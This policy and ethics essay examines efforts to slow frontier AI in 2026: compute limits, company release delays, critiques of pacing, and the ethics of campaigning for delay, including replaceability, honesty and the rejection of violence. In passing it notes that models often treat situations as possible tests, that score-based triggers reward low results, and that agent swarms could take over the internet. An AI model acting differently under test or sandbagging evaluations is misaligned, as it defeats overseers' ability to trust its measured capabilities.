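Limiting the pace of AI requires a way to measure it. Regulators have often used computing power, as Scher and colleagues do, because they can count chips and hours. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in capabilities, which is a reason to doubt that measure. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some of the most capable models in the world at the time. Outsiders have usually overestimated the number of operations.

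A limit on computing power alone would quickly lose its force because algorithms keep improving. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimates that they become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, in a little over two and a half years, a training run at the draft treaty's ceiling would produce a model as good as one that takes a hundred times as many operations today. The treaty therefore depends on its restrictions on research.

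Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to find better algorithms. Limiting the chips available for experiments could therefore slow progress even if limiting the size of the final training run did not.

Measuring capability directly avoids the problem of algorithms but creates others. Developers can train a model to do well on a particular test, and models now often treat their situation as a possible test. If a high score will trigger a delay, companies also have a reason to prefer low scores. Embedded evaluators are useful here too, because they can watch how a company produces its results.

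### Has anything slowed?

Some government and company decisions have delayed AI training or releases. Earlier in 2026 the US government blocked new models from Anthropic and OpenAI on national-security grounds, and both companies held them back until it reversed the orders, according to AFP. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused training for about two weeks. In late September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says that its stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

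This account comes from OpenAI, which has not published the dates on which it would otherwise have released each model. The shelved model makes the account credible, since few companies abandon a finished product for show. But the delay to customers was short, because a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

Delaying a model's release does not necessarily delay the development of more capable models, because the company can still use the unreleased model to write code and run experiments for its successor. Release requirements may therefore protect people from a faulty product without slowing the self-improvement that worries Amodei most. A pause in training, or a waiting period before a company uses a new model in its own research, affects capability more directly.

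The best evidence about capability suggests that progress is accelerating. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimates that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. If we assume, generously, that Anthropic makes no progress during a six-week delay to its next training run, and progresses at twice the old pace for the other 46 weeks of the year, it would still make about 1.8 years' worth of progress at the old pace. To return to the old pace, it would have to make no progress for half of each year.

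METR's estimate does not show that pacing has failed. METR assessed the company in October, only weeks after Amodei's first essay, and AI might be advancing even faster if the companies had delayed nothing. But nobody has found evidence of a general slowdown. By December 2026, campaigners had affected companies' pre-release checks much more than the speed of AI progress.

Bostrom would classify the companies' delays as a leader using up some of its lead, which he considers the most attractive kind of pause. It needs no new authority to enforce it and ends by itself when a competitor catches up, so it can't last long when companies are only a few months apart. He thinks a government moratorium could last longer but would carry more risk of bureaucracy and military exemptions, and that an international ban would be the most likely to become permanent.

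### Too weak, self-serving or harmful

People who find pacing too weak can draw a strong argument from Amodei's own statements. He believes an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk, but says democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would catch up within about a year. Pacing therefore can't provide the time Amodei wants unless China slows down too.

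Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, attacks the strategy behind the proposal. Amodei hopes to start a "race to the top", in which a successful and careful company attracts good staff and pushes competitors to adopt its safety practices. Mowshowitz accepts that this happens, and that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems. But Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to stay influential, which makes others race too, and that even its own safety standards are "woefully inadequate". Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and that a company in second place can still set an example, though he thinks a leader does so more effectively. Whether the added speed is worthwhile depends on how much safer rivals become, which nobody has measured.

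David Sacks, an investor and Trump's former AI adviser, argues that the companies are acting in their own interest. Rules that a large company can afford to follow may shut out smaller competitors, which economists call regulatory capture. Sacks also suspects that the companies fear lawsuits if their products enable a serious cyberattack. He argues that if they think their unreleased models are dangerous, they can slow down without anybody's permission, and he dared them to do it. The timing added to the suspicion, since Anthropic was leading the race when it asked everyone to slow down and went public two months later.

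The dare was fair, and the companies have partly met it by admitting evaluators and delaying some models before any law required it. Their motives are harder to judge. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026) writes that he signed the July statement because he agreed with it, and that everyone he knows among the signatories is sincere. That is some evidence about the employees but very little about the companies. The terms Amodei asks for are better evidence. He opposes any weakening of the companies' legal liability, wants no protection for a company merely because it obeyed the new rules, and would let states go beyond federal law. A company trying to escape lawsuits would ask for the opposite. But his chip controls hurt Chinese competitors, so self-interest and safety are both reasons to support them.

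Trump and Sacks also can't both be right, since Trump expects strong regulation to ruin the leading companies and Sacks expects it to protect them from newcomers. Even if Anthropic did benefit, that wouldn't show that slowing down is a bad idea, just as a vaccine company's profits don't show that its vaccine fails.

Critics who consider a slowdown harmful mostly argue that China would overtake the United States. If the most careful developers stop while others continue, a less cautious developer may build the first superintelligence. Amodei accepts this premise, so he supports slowing down by no more than the length of the US lead. He and Trump disagree about how much of that lead the country can safely give up, and Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that it has enough time for reasonable precautions.

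Other critics fear that a slowdown would concentrate power. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, backed independent auditors but insisted that a handful of organisations must not control the most advanced AI. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies*, a response to an earlier essay by Amodei, argues that if the risks are as large as he says, no single group of countries should govern them. It recommends a United Nations process on verification and a body with wider support that could certify or restrict the most dangerous systems. Such a body would be more legitimate than an agreement among a few companies, but it would take longer to create.

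### Bostrom's list of backfires

Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. He gives no probabilities. Most of his cases require a long pause, which hasn't happened, so the record can test mainly the ones about campaigns:

| Possible backfire | What has happened | Verdict of the record |
|---|---|---|
| A pause comes too early, and people refuse a more useful one later | Nobody paused in 2023, and more people support slowing now | Untested for a pause, contradicted for a campaign |
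| No catastrophe follows the warnings, and those who gave them lose credit | Support inside the companies grew after 2023 | Contradicted so far |
| Badly designed rules add paperwork without safety | Companies are hiring auditors before the standards are due | Too early to judge |
| The campaign intensifies rivalry between countries | Angry replies from Washington and Beijing, then steps towards a hotline | Mixed |
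| A national-security exemption moves AI into the military | No moratorium, so no exemption | Untested |
| Opinion polarises | Trump called the warnings a hoax, and the parties in Congress mostly disagree | Partly supported |
| AI companies close ranks to play down the risk | Most of the leading companies did the opposite, but Nvidia's head did not | Mostly contradicted |
| Development moves to less careful places, or jumps ahead when the pause ends | Only brief pauses by single companies | Untested |
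| A temporary pause becomes a permanent ban | OpenAI resumed training after two weeks | Untested |

Of these worries, the one about discredited warnings is most clearly contradicted by the record. The signatories of the 2023 letter got no pause, and no catastrophe followed. Three years later, the heads of the companies that had ignored them were asking for slower progress. The attack on Hugging Face probably did more to persuade them than the letter did, but the earlier warnings evidently hadn't made the subject disreputable.

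This could still change, because Amodei's warning covers a period of 6 to 12 months, which ends between March and September 2027. He predicted only that a swarm of agents could be capable of taking over the internet, not that one would do it. If nothing happens, opponents will probably ignore that distinction, and the public may remember the warning as a failed prediction when campaigners need support in 2028. The 2023 letter avoided this risk because it gave no date for a disaster.

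The evidence on polarisation is less encouraging. Republican leaders now publicly oppose slowing down and would find it awkward to change their position. But the split is incomplete. Johnson wanted safeguards, one Republican backs the SAFE AI Act, and Trump signed an accord on outside audits 15 days after calling the warnings a hoax. We also cannot tell how much of the split the campaign caused, since the administration favoured light regulation before Amodei wrote anything.

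Militarisation remains a serious possibility, although nobody has tested it. The US government's temporary blocks on new models show that it is already willing to decide on security grounds who may have them. If a moratorium exempted the military, the most capable systems could end up in the part of the state that outsiders are least able to inspect. A treaty like the one Scher and colleagues drafted would reduce this risk by covering governments as well as companies, provided inspectors could enter military sites.

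The risk that a pause becomes permanent depends on how it is supposed to end. The 2023 letter proposed a pause with a minimum length but no fixed end. The pauses proposed in the 2025 statement and the draft treaty would last until people had solved a problem, and they might never agree that they had. Bostrom compares such a delay to a swimmer who means to enter cold water but keeps deciding to wait a little longer. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each generation of them may find that postponing superintelligence suits it, while others grow old and die. He thinks competition would probably prevent this unless one authority controlled the timing. Amodei's version of pacing avoids the problem because capability never stops rising, but that also means it offers no protection if the next level of capability is already too dangerous.

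## The ethics of campaigning for delay

### Who pays for delay

If campaigners win a delay, it affects everyone, and some people may die because of it. About 62 million people die each year, but only the deaths that earlier AI would have prevented can be attributed to the delay. Suppose that AI would eventually halve yearly deaths and has a 90% chance of arriving without a catastrophe. A year's delay would then result in about 28 million additional deaths (62 million × 0.5 × 0.9). If AI prevented only a tenth of deaths, the figure would be about 5.6 million, still more than four times the number of people who die on the world's roads each year.

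With about 8.2 billion people alive, reducing the chance of extinction by one percentage point saves 82 million lives on average. A reduction of half a point would therefore outweigh even the larger of these losses. But these totals don't show that different people gain and lose.

The people harmed by delay are those who die after a treatment would have reached them but before it actually does. Bostrom expects systems just short of superintelligence to reduce death rates slowly, because new treatments have to pass clinical trials and then spread around the world. If a superintelligence faced the same obstacles and its treatments took ten years to reach patients, delaying it from 2028 to 2029 would harm people who fall fatally ill around 2038, not someone who dies in 2030. Patients dying today make the most moving case for speed, but they might gain nothing from it.

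Bostrom argues that concern for the worse off favours speed. A prioritarian view gives extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off, such as the old, the sick and the poor, and he thinks these groups should want superintelligence soonest. They have less to lose if it fails and more to gain if it works, and the old and sick are less able to wait for better odds. Poor countries have younger populations, but he notes that people there still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

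Suppose, using invented numbers, that launching superintelligence now has a 20% chance of killing everybody, and that ten years of safety work would halve that. A successful launch gives everyone then alive another 100 years. An 80-year-old has a 30% chance of surviving the wait and lives through seven years of it on average, while a 20-year-old is certain to survive. For a group of one old person and four young ones, the expected years of life are:

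| | Launch now | Wait ten years |
|---|---|---|
| The old person | 80 | 34 |
| Each young person | 80 | 100 |
| Total, if everyone counts equally | 400 | 434 |
| Total, if the old person counts double | 480 | 468 |

Giving extra weight to the old person reverses the answer, so it matters whether the old are worse off. Bostrom considers several ways of deciding this. If the worst off are those with the fewest years left, the old have the strongest claim. If they are those with the shortest total lives, the old in rich countries still tend to be worse off, because today's children can expect decades of medical progress. But on what he calls the "full cup" view, dying before about seventy is a misfortune and living much longer adds little, so the young have the stronger claim and the best launch date is significantly later.

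Bostrom rejects the full cup view because the hardships of old age come from illness and loneliness, which AI might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their lives even when ill.

A bigger weakness is that Bostrom gives extra weight to people who would be badly off without superintelligence. If that weight goes instead to whoever ends up worst off, a ten-year-old who dies in a failed launch has a stronger claim than almost anyone, so the same concern favours caution. The argument also assumes that the poor would get the new medicine promptly. Effective HIV treatment reached rich countries in 1996, but most African patients who needed it still had none in 2003.

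### Consent to risk

Even if a launch would benefit most people, somebody has to decide whether to take the risk. Joe Carlsmith is a philosopher who joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its AI model, Claude. He thinks AI has a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's entire future. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he writes that no private company, including Anthropic, should be able to impose this kind of risk on every living human.

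People impose risks on each other without asking. An American driver, for example, has roughly a 1 in 30,000 chance of killing a pedestrian in any year. We accept this because the risk is small, most people benefit from cars, and the law can punish drivers and compensate families afterwards. If AI had a 10% chance of killing everyone, only the second reason could apply, and only if the benefits were widely shared.

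Supporters of speed can answer that the sick haven't consented to delay either. If a government stopped a surgeon from operating, most people would say it had harmed the patient, and a ban on AI that delays a cure looks similar. But the surgeon endangers only the patient, so a closer comparison is a factory that makes a life-saving drug and has a one in ten chance of blowing up the town. Officials who close the factory until it is safer don't violate the patients' rights, because nobody has a right to a medicine that is so dangerous to others to produce. The officials still owe the patients a good reason for the closure, and they should have the factory repaired quickly.

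If consent had to be unanimous, one person could block AI forever and another could block every delay. The October 2025 statement against superintelligence instead calls for "strong public buy-in". Bostrom warns that what people say they want may not match their interests, because they can misjudge the risks or give the answer that sounds respectable. That is true of patients too, yet a surgeon has to respect a refusal even if it rests on a mistake. The objection from consent is therefore strong against companies that decide alone, but weaker against a launch that most people had approved after being properly informed.

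Carlsmith doesn't think AI's medical and economic benefits currently justify the risk of building superintelligence. He thinks the only viable justification is that somebody else will build it anyway.

### If others will build it anyway

In 1975 the philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if nobody did the work, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it otherwise. Glover points out that there will always be other applicants to be hired killers or concentration camp guards too, so the excuse seems to permit almost anything.

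Glover separates this argument from the claim that one person's share of a harm is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred armed bandits each steal one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The next week, feeling guilty, each bandit instead takes a single bean from every plate. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, but the village goes just as hungry. He concludes that when many small acts add up to a noticeable harm, each person is responsible for a fraction of it. He calls this the principle of divisibility.

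The principle applies to AI. Suppose that 10,000 people are advancing the most capable systems, and that AI would arrive a year later if they all stopped for a year. Each person's share of that delay is about 53 minutes. If AI will kill everyone when it arrives, an extra 53 minutes for each of 8.2 billion people adds up to about 820,000 years of life.

Divisibility doesn't answer the person who says that a replacement would do the same work. MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, gives the example of a charity worker who saves ten lives a week in a job where the next applicant would save nine. By taking the job, she saves one extra life. The same subtraction works for harm. Suppose that an engineer who believes AI is harmful gets an offer from an AI company, and that the engineer's work there would make AI arrive ten hours sooner. What refusing achieves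 depends on what happens to the post:

| If the engineer declines | Delay to AI |
|---|---|
| An equally good replacement comes from outside AI | 0 hours |
| A replacement who is 80% as good comes from outside AI | 2 hours |
| The post has a 30% chance of staying empty, and otherwise goes to that replacement | 4.4 hours |
| That replacement leaves a rival AI company, which can't fill the gap | 10 hours |
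| A keener replacement gets 20% more done | AI comes 2 hours sooner |

Todd (2012) points out in *Which ethical careers make a difference?* that a replacement has to leave another job, which somebody else may then fill, and so on. The row with the rival company illustrates this. The company loses only two hours of progress, but its rival loses the other eight, so the whole industry is one engineer short. If Borretti is right that the same few people move between the leading companies, this row is the most realistic for a top researcher. The rows near the top are more realistic for a junior programmer with hundreds of competitors.

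In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), 80,000 Hours, the careers advice organisation that MacAskill and Todd co-founded, apologised for sometimes suggesting that a worker's direct effect is close to zero and for using this as a partial defence of harmful jobs. It warned that people usually don't know how replaceable they are, and that "50% of a lot of harm is still a lot of harm". It added that most moral theories outside consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter, forbid harming someone even if they will suffer the harm anyway, such as shooting a man whom a hitman is about to shoot.

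Glover was a consequentialist, so he looked for other effects of taking the job. A scientist who refuses on principle can slightly change what colleagues consider respectable, and can criticise the work without looking like a hypocrite. Some of these effects reinforce themselves, and Glover calls them spirals. If each refusal persuades half a person on average to refuse as well, one refusal eventually leads to two in total. But he admits that such effects don't always decide the matter. An unknown scientist with a large family and no other offers might do more good by accepting.

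Glover also thinks unfairness is a good objection to leaving a sacrifice to others only if doing so makes things harder for them. *Making No Difference* (2021), Pomona College's lecture notes on the essay, objects that someone who cares about fairness can think it wrong to leave the sacrifice to others even if this adds nothing to their burden. An engineer who wants a slowdown but takes a salary that like-minded colleagues refuse could be criticized as unfair on these grounds.

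MacAskill goes further than Glover and argues that a controversial job can be the better choice if the worker does no more harm than a replacement would and gives away much of the salary. He cites Oskar Schindler, who deliberately ran munitions factories inefficiently for the Nazis and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. A critic writing for the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics replies that people feel wholly responsible for the good they do but less responsible for the harm, because they share the blame for it. The critic quotes a Wall Street veteran who said the mortgage industry would have to donate "more than they have ever made" to undo its damage. An AI engineer who expects to make a company more careful also has much less evidence for that benefit than Schindler, who knew exactly whom he was saving.

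Carlsmith thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, but he isn't sure, and he doesn't think the answer settles whether he should work there. He accepts that people who join a harmful organisation should expect, as a first approximation, to strengthen whatever it is doing. The exception is someone whose particular work has the opposite effect, such as testing models for danger and publishing the results. One reader replied that he could have campaigned for a treaty instead. That is the right comparison, because a job should be judged against what the person would otherwise have done. Few people, however, have Carlsmith's chance of influencing either the company or a treaty.

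Some people would refuse to work on AI they think is harmful, whatever the consequences. Glover names this attitude after Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that a lie may come into the world and even rule it, but not with his help. Glover admires such people but thinks that keeping one's hands clean can be self-indulgent if others suffer for it. For most engineers who think AI is harmful, refusing on principle and weighing the consequences lead to the same choice, because these engineers can usually find other well-paid work and refusing is likely to delay AI at least slightly. The two approaches conflict only for someone with good evidence that they could make a dangerous project safer from inside.

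### Allies with other reasons

Many people want AI to slow down for reasons unrelated to extinction. Artists object to the unpaid use of their work, employees fear for their jobs, and neighbours of data centres worry about electricity and water. A campaigner who fears an AI takeover may want the same law as these groups while thinking that critics exaggerate the water use or that cheaper art is a good thing.

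The case for a coalition of people with different objections to AI is that political movements seldom win without members who disagree about a great deal, and that insisting on one shared reason would exclude most of the public. The case against is that such coalitions have also blocked nuclear power and new housing. Complaints about lost jobs or broken traditions apply to almost every important technology. Someone who credits technology with most of humanity's progress needs a strong reason to stop any part of it, and the danger of extinction is one that applies to few other technologies. If the campaign wins on the general complaints, it strengthens arguments that its own members would reject if they were used against the next technology.

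Alliances can also change what people believe. Campaigners who share a platform have little incentive to correct each other, and they can start by tolerating a claim because it is useful, then repeat it, and then believe it. This damages a movement whose main asset is its judgement about an uncertain risk.

The allies' reasons for wanting a delay also affect the law. A coalition built around jobs might win limits on the use of AI in offices but none on the training of more capable models, so the public would lose some of AI's benefits without being any safer. Its members may also disagree about when to end a pause. Once a model has passed its safety tests, people who feared a takeover will want to end the pause, but people who feared unemployment will have no reason to.

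These problems are smaller when groups ally over a particular measure, such as outside audits, and each gives its own reasons for supporting it. A group doesn't have to correct every mistake an ally makes, but it is responsible for any mistake it repeats in its own leaflets, and its campaigners should answer honestly if a journalist asks about water use.

### What honesty requires

Someone who believes that AI will arrive eventually can campaign to slow it without contradiction, but can't honestly promise to prevent it. Asking for a delay implies that the date can move and that the extra time is worth having. A slogan about stopping superintelligence could mean either delaying it or preventing it permanently. People who give up a job or their savings for the campaign should know which of these its leaders think is possible.

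Campaigners can honestly ask for more than they expect to get. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody will put their treaty into practice tomorrow, and offer it as an end goal to be reached in stages. They also list what the world would lose under it. A campaigner who follows their example would tell a cancer patient that a delay might deprive them of a cure, and would explain why it still seems right.

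Campaigners have a motive to conceal their forecast that AI will arrive anyway, because prevention is a more inspiring cause than postponement. A consequentialist might argue that a useful deception is justified. Glover discusses this as esoteric morality, meaning moral rules that work only if few people know about them. He sees no contradiction in a morality that sometimes requires secrecy, and he thinks consequences can justify a few deceptions. But he considers a policy of constant lying much harder to defend, since people who lie in one part of their lives find it difficult to stay honest in the rest. A campaign that concealed its real forecast would have to keep lying for years to its members, reporters and legislators. If they found out, they would also have reason to doubt its warnings about AI.

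Campaigners should also be honest about numbers. If they quote a 70% chance of extinction in a leaflet, they should add that the median AI researcher gives 10%, and that the 70% estimate is for a world with no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

People inside the companies have a similar duty, because the public may read their employment as an endorsement. Carlsmith published his doubts partly to prevent that. Before he joined Anthropic, they agreed that he would need its approval only for public writing about his work there, and he says losing the freedom to write would be a strong reason to leave. Most employees lack his bargaining power, so outsiders can infer very little about their views from their silence.

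### Stigma, sabotage and violence

Some campaigners want to make work on advanced AI shameful. *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people working in the AGI industry* argues that moral judgements apply to people rather than to abstract forces such as competition. If campaigners say an industry is gambling with everyone's children but won't call the people in it evil, they look as if they don't believe their own warnings.

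Glover gives a good reason not to stigmatise the people who build AI. He distinguishes judging an act from judging the person who does it, and notes that we often admire people while thinking they have chosen wrongly. A campaigner can say that training a dangerous model is wrong and still accept that many of the people doing it are trying to reduce the risk. Stigma also affects conscientious people most. If it drives them out and leaves indifferent people in charge, the company may slow down a little but become much less careful.

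Philosophers have also discussed using AI accidents, or the anger of people who lose their jobs to automation, to build support for a ban. Campaigners may fairly point to an accident that has happened, as many did after the attack on Hugging Face. But it would be wrong to let an accident happen because it would help the cause, so anyone who learns of a flaw that could hurt people has to report it.

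Campaign groups such as PauseAI reject violence, and the reasoning about replacement supports them. Killing a researcher removes one person from the industry, as a resignation does, and might delay AI by a few hours. This undermines the crude argument that, if AI endangers eight billion lives, an attack that delays it could save far more people than it kills. An attack would also frighten employees who might otherwise have spoken up, and give governments a reason to treat every critic as a threat. Bostrom lists radicalisation among the ways a campaign for a pause can backfire, because it can polarise opinion until careful safety policy becomes impossible.

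Violence would be wrong even if it worked better than that. The victims have a right not to be killed, and the attacker would be relying on a probability that informed people put anywhere from under 1% to over 50%. A rule that let people kill whenever they were convinced that enough lives were at stake would also let someone kill the campaigners if they were convinced that each year of delay leads to 28 million deaths.

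Sabotaging equipment is less serious than attacking people, but it has many of the same faults. A company can replace a damaged data centre, and the saboteur decides alone for everyone who depends on it. Peaceful protest and strikes put pressure on companies without taking the decision from the public.

People who reject private violence can still support the use of force by states. Any law that limits AI depends on the state's power to fine companies and close data centres, and the AI Futures Project wants countries to be able to destroy one another's chips if a treaty collapses. Unlike a lone attacker, a democratic government acts under public rules and answers to courts and voters. But a strike on another country's data centre could start a war, and people who campaign for a treaty enforced that way should disclose that risk when they ask for support.
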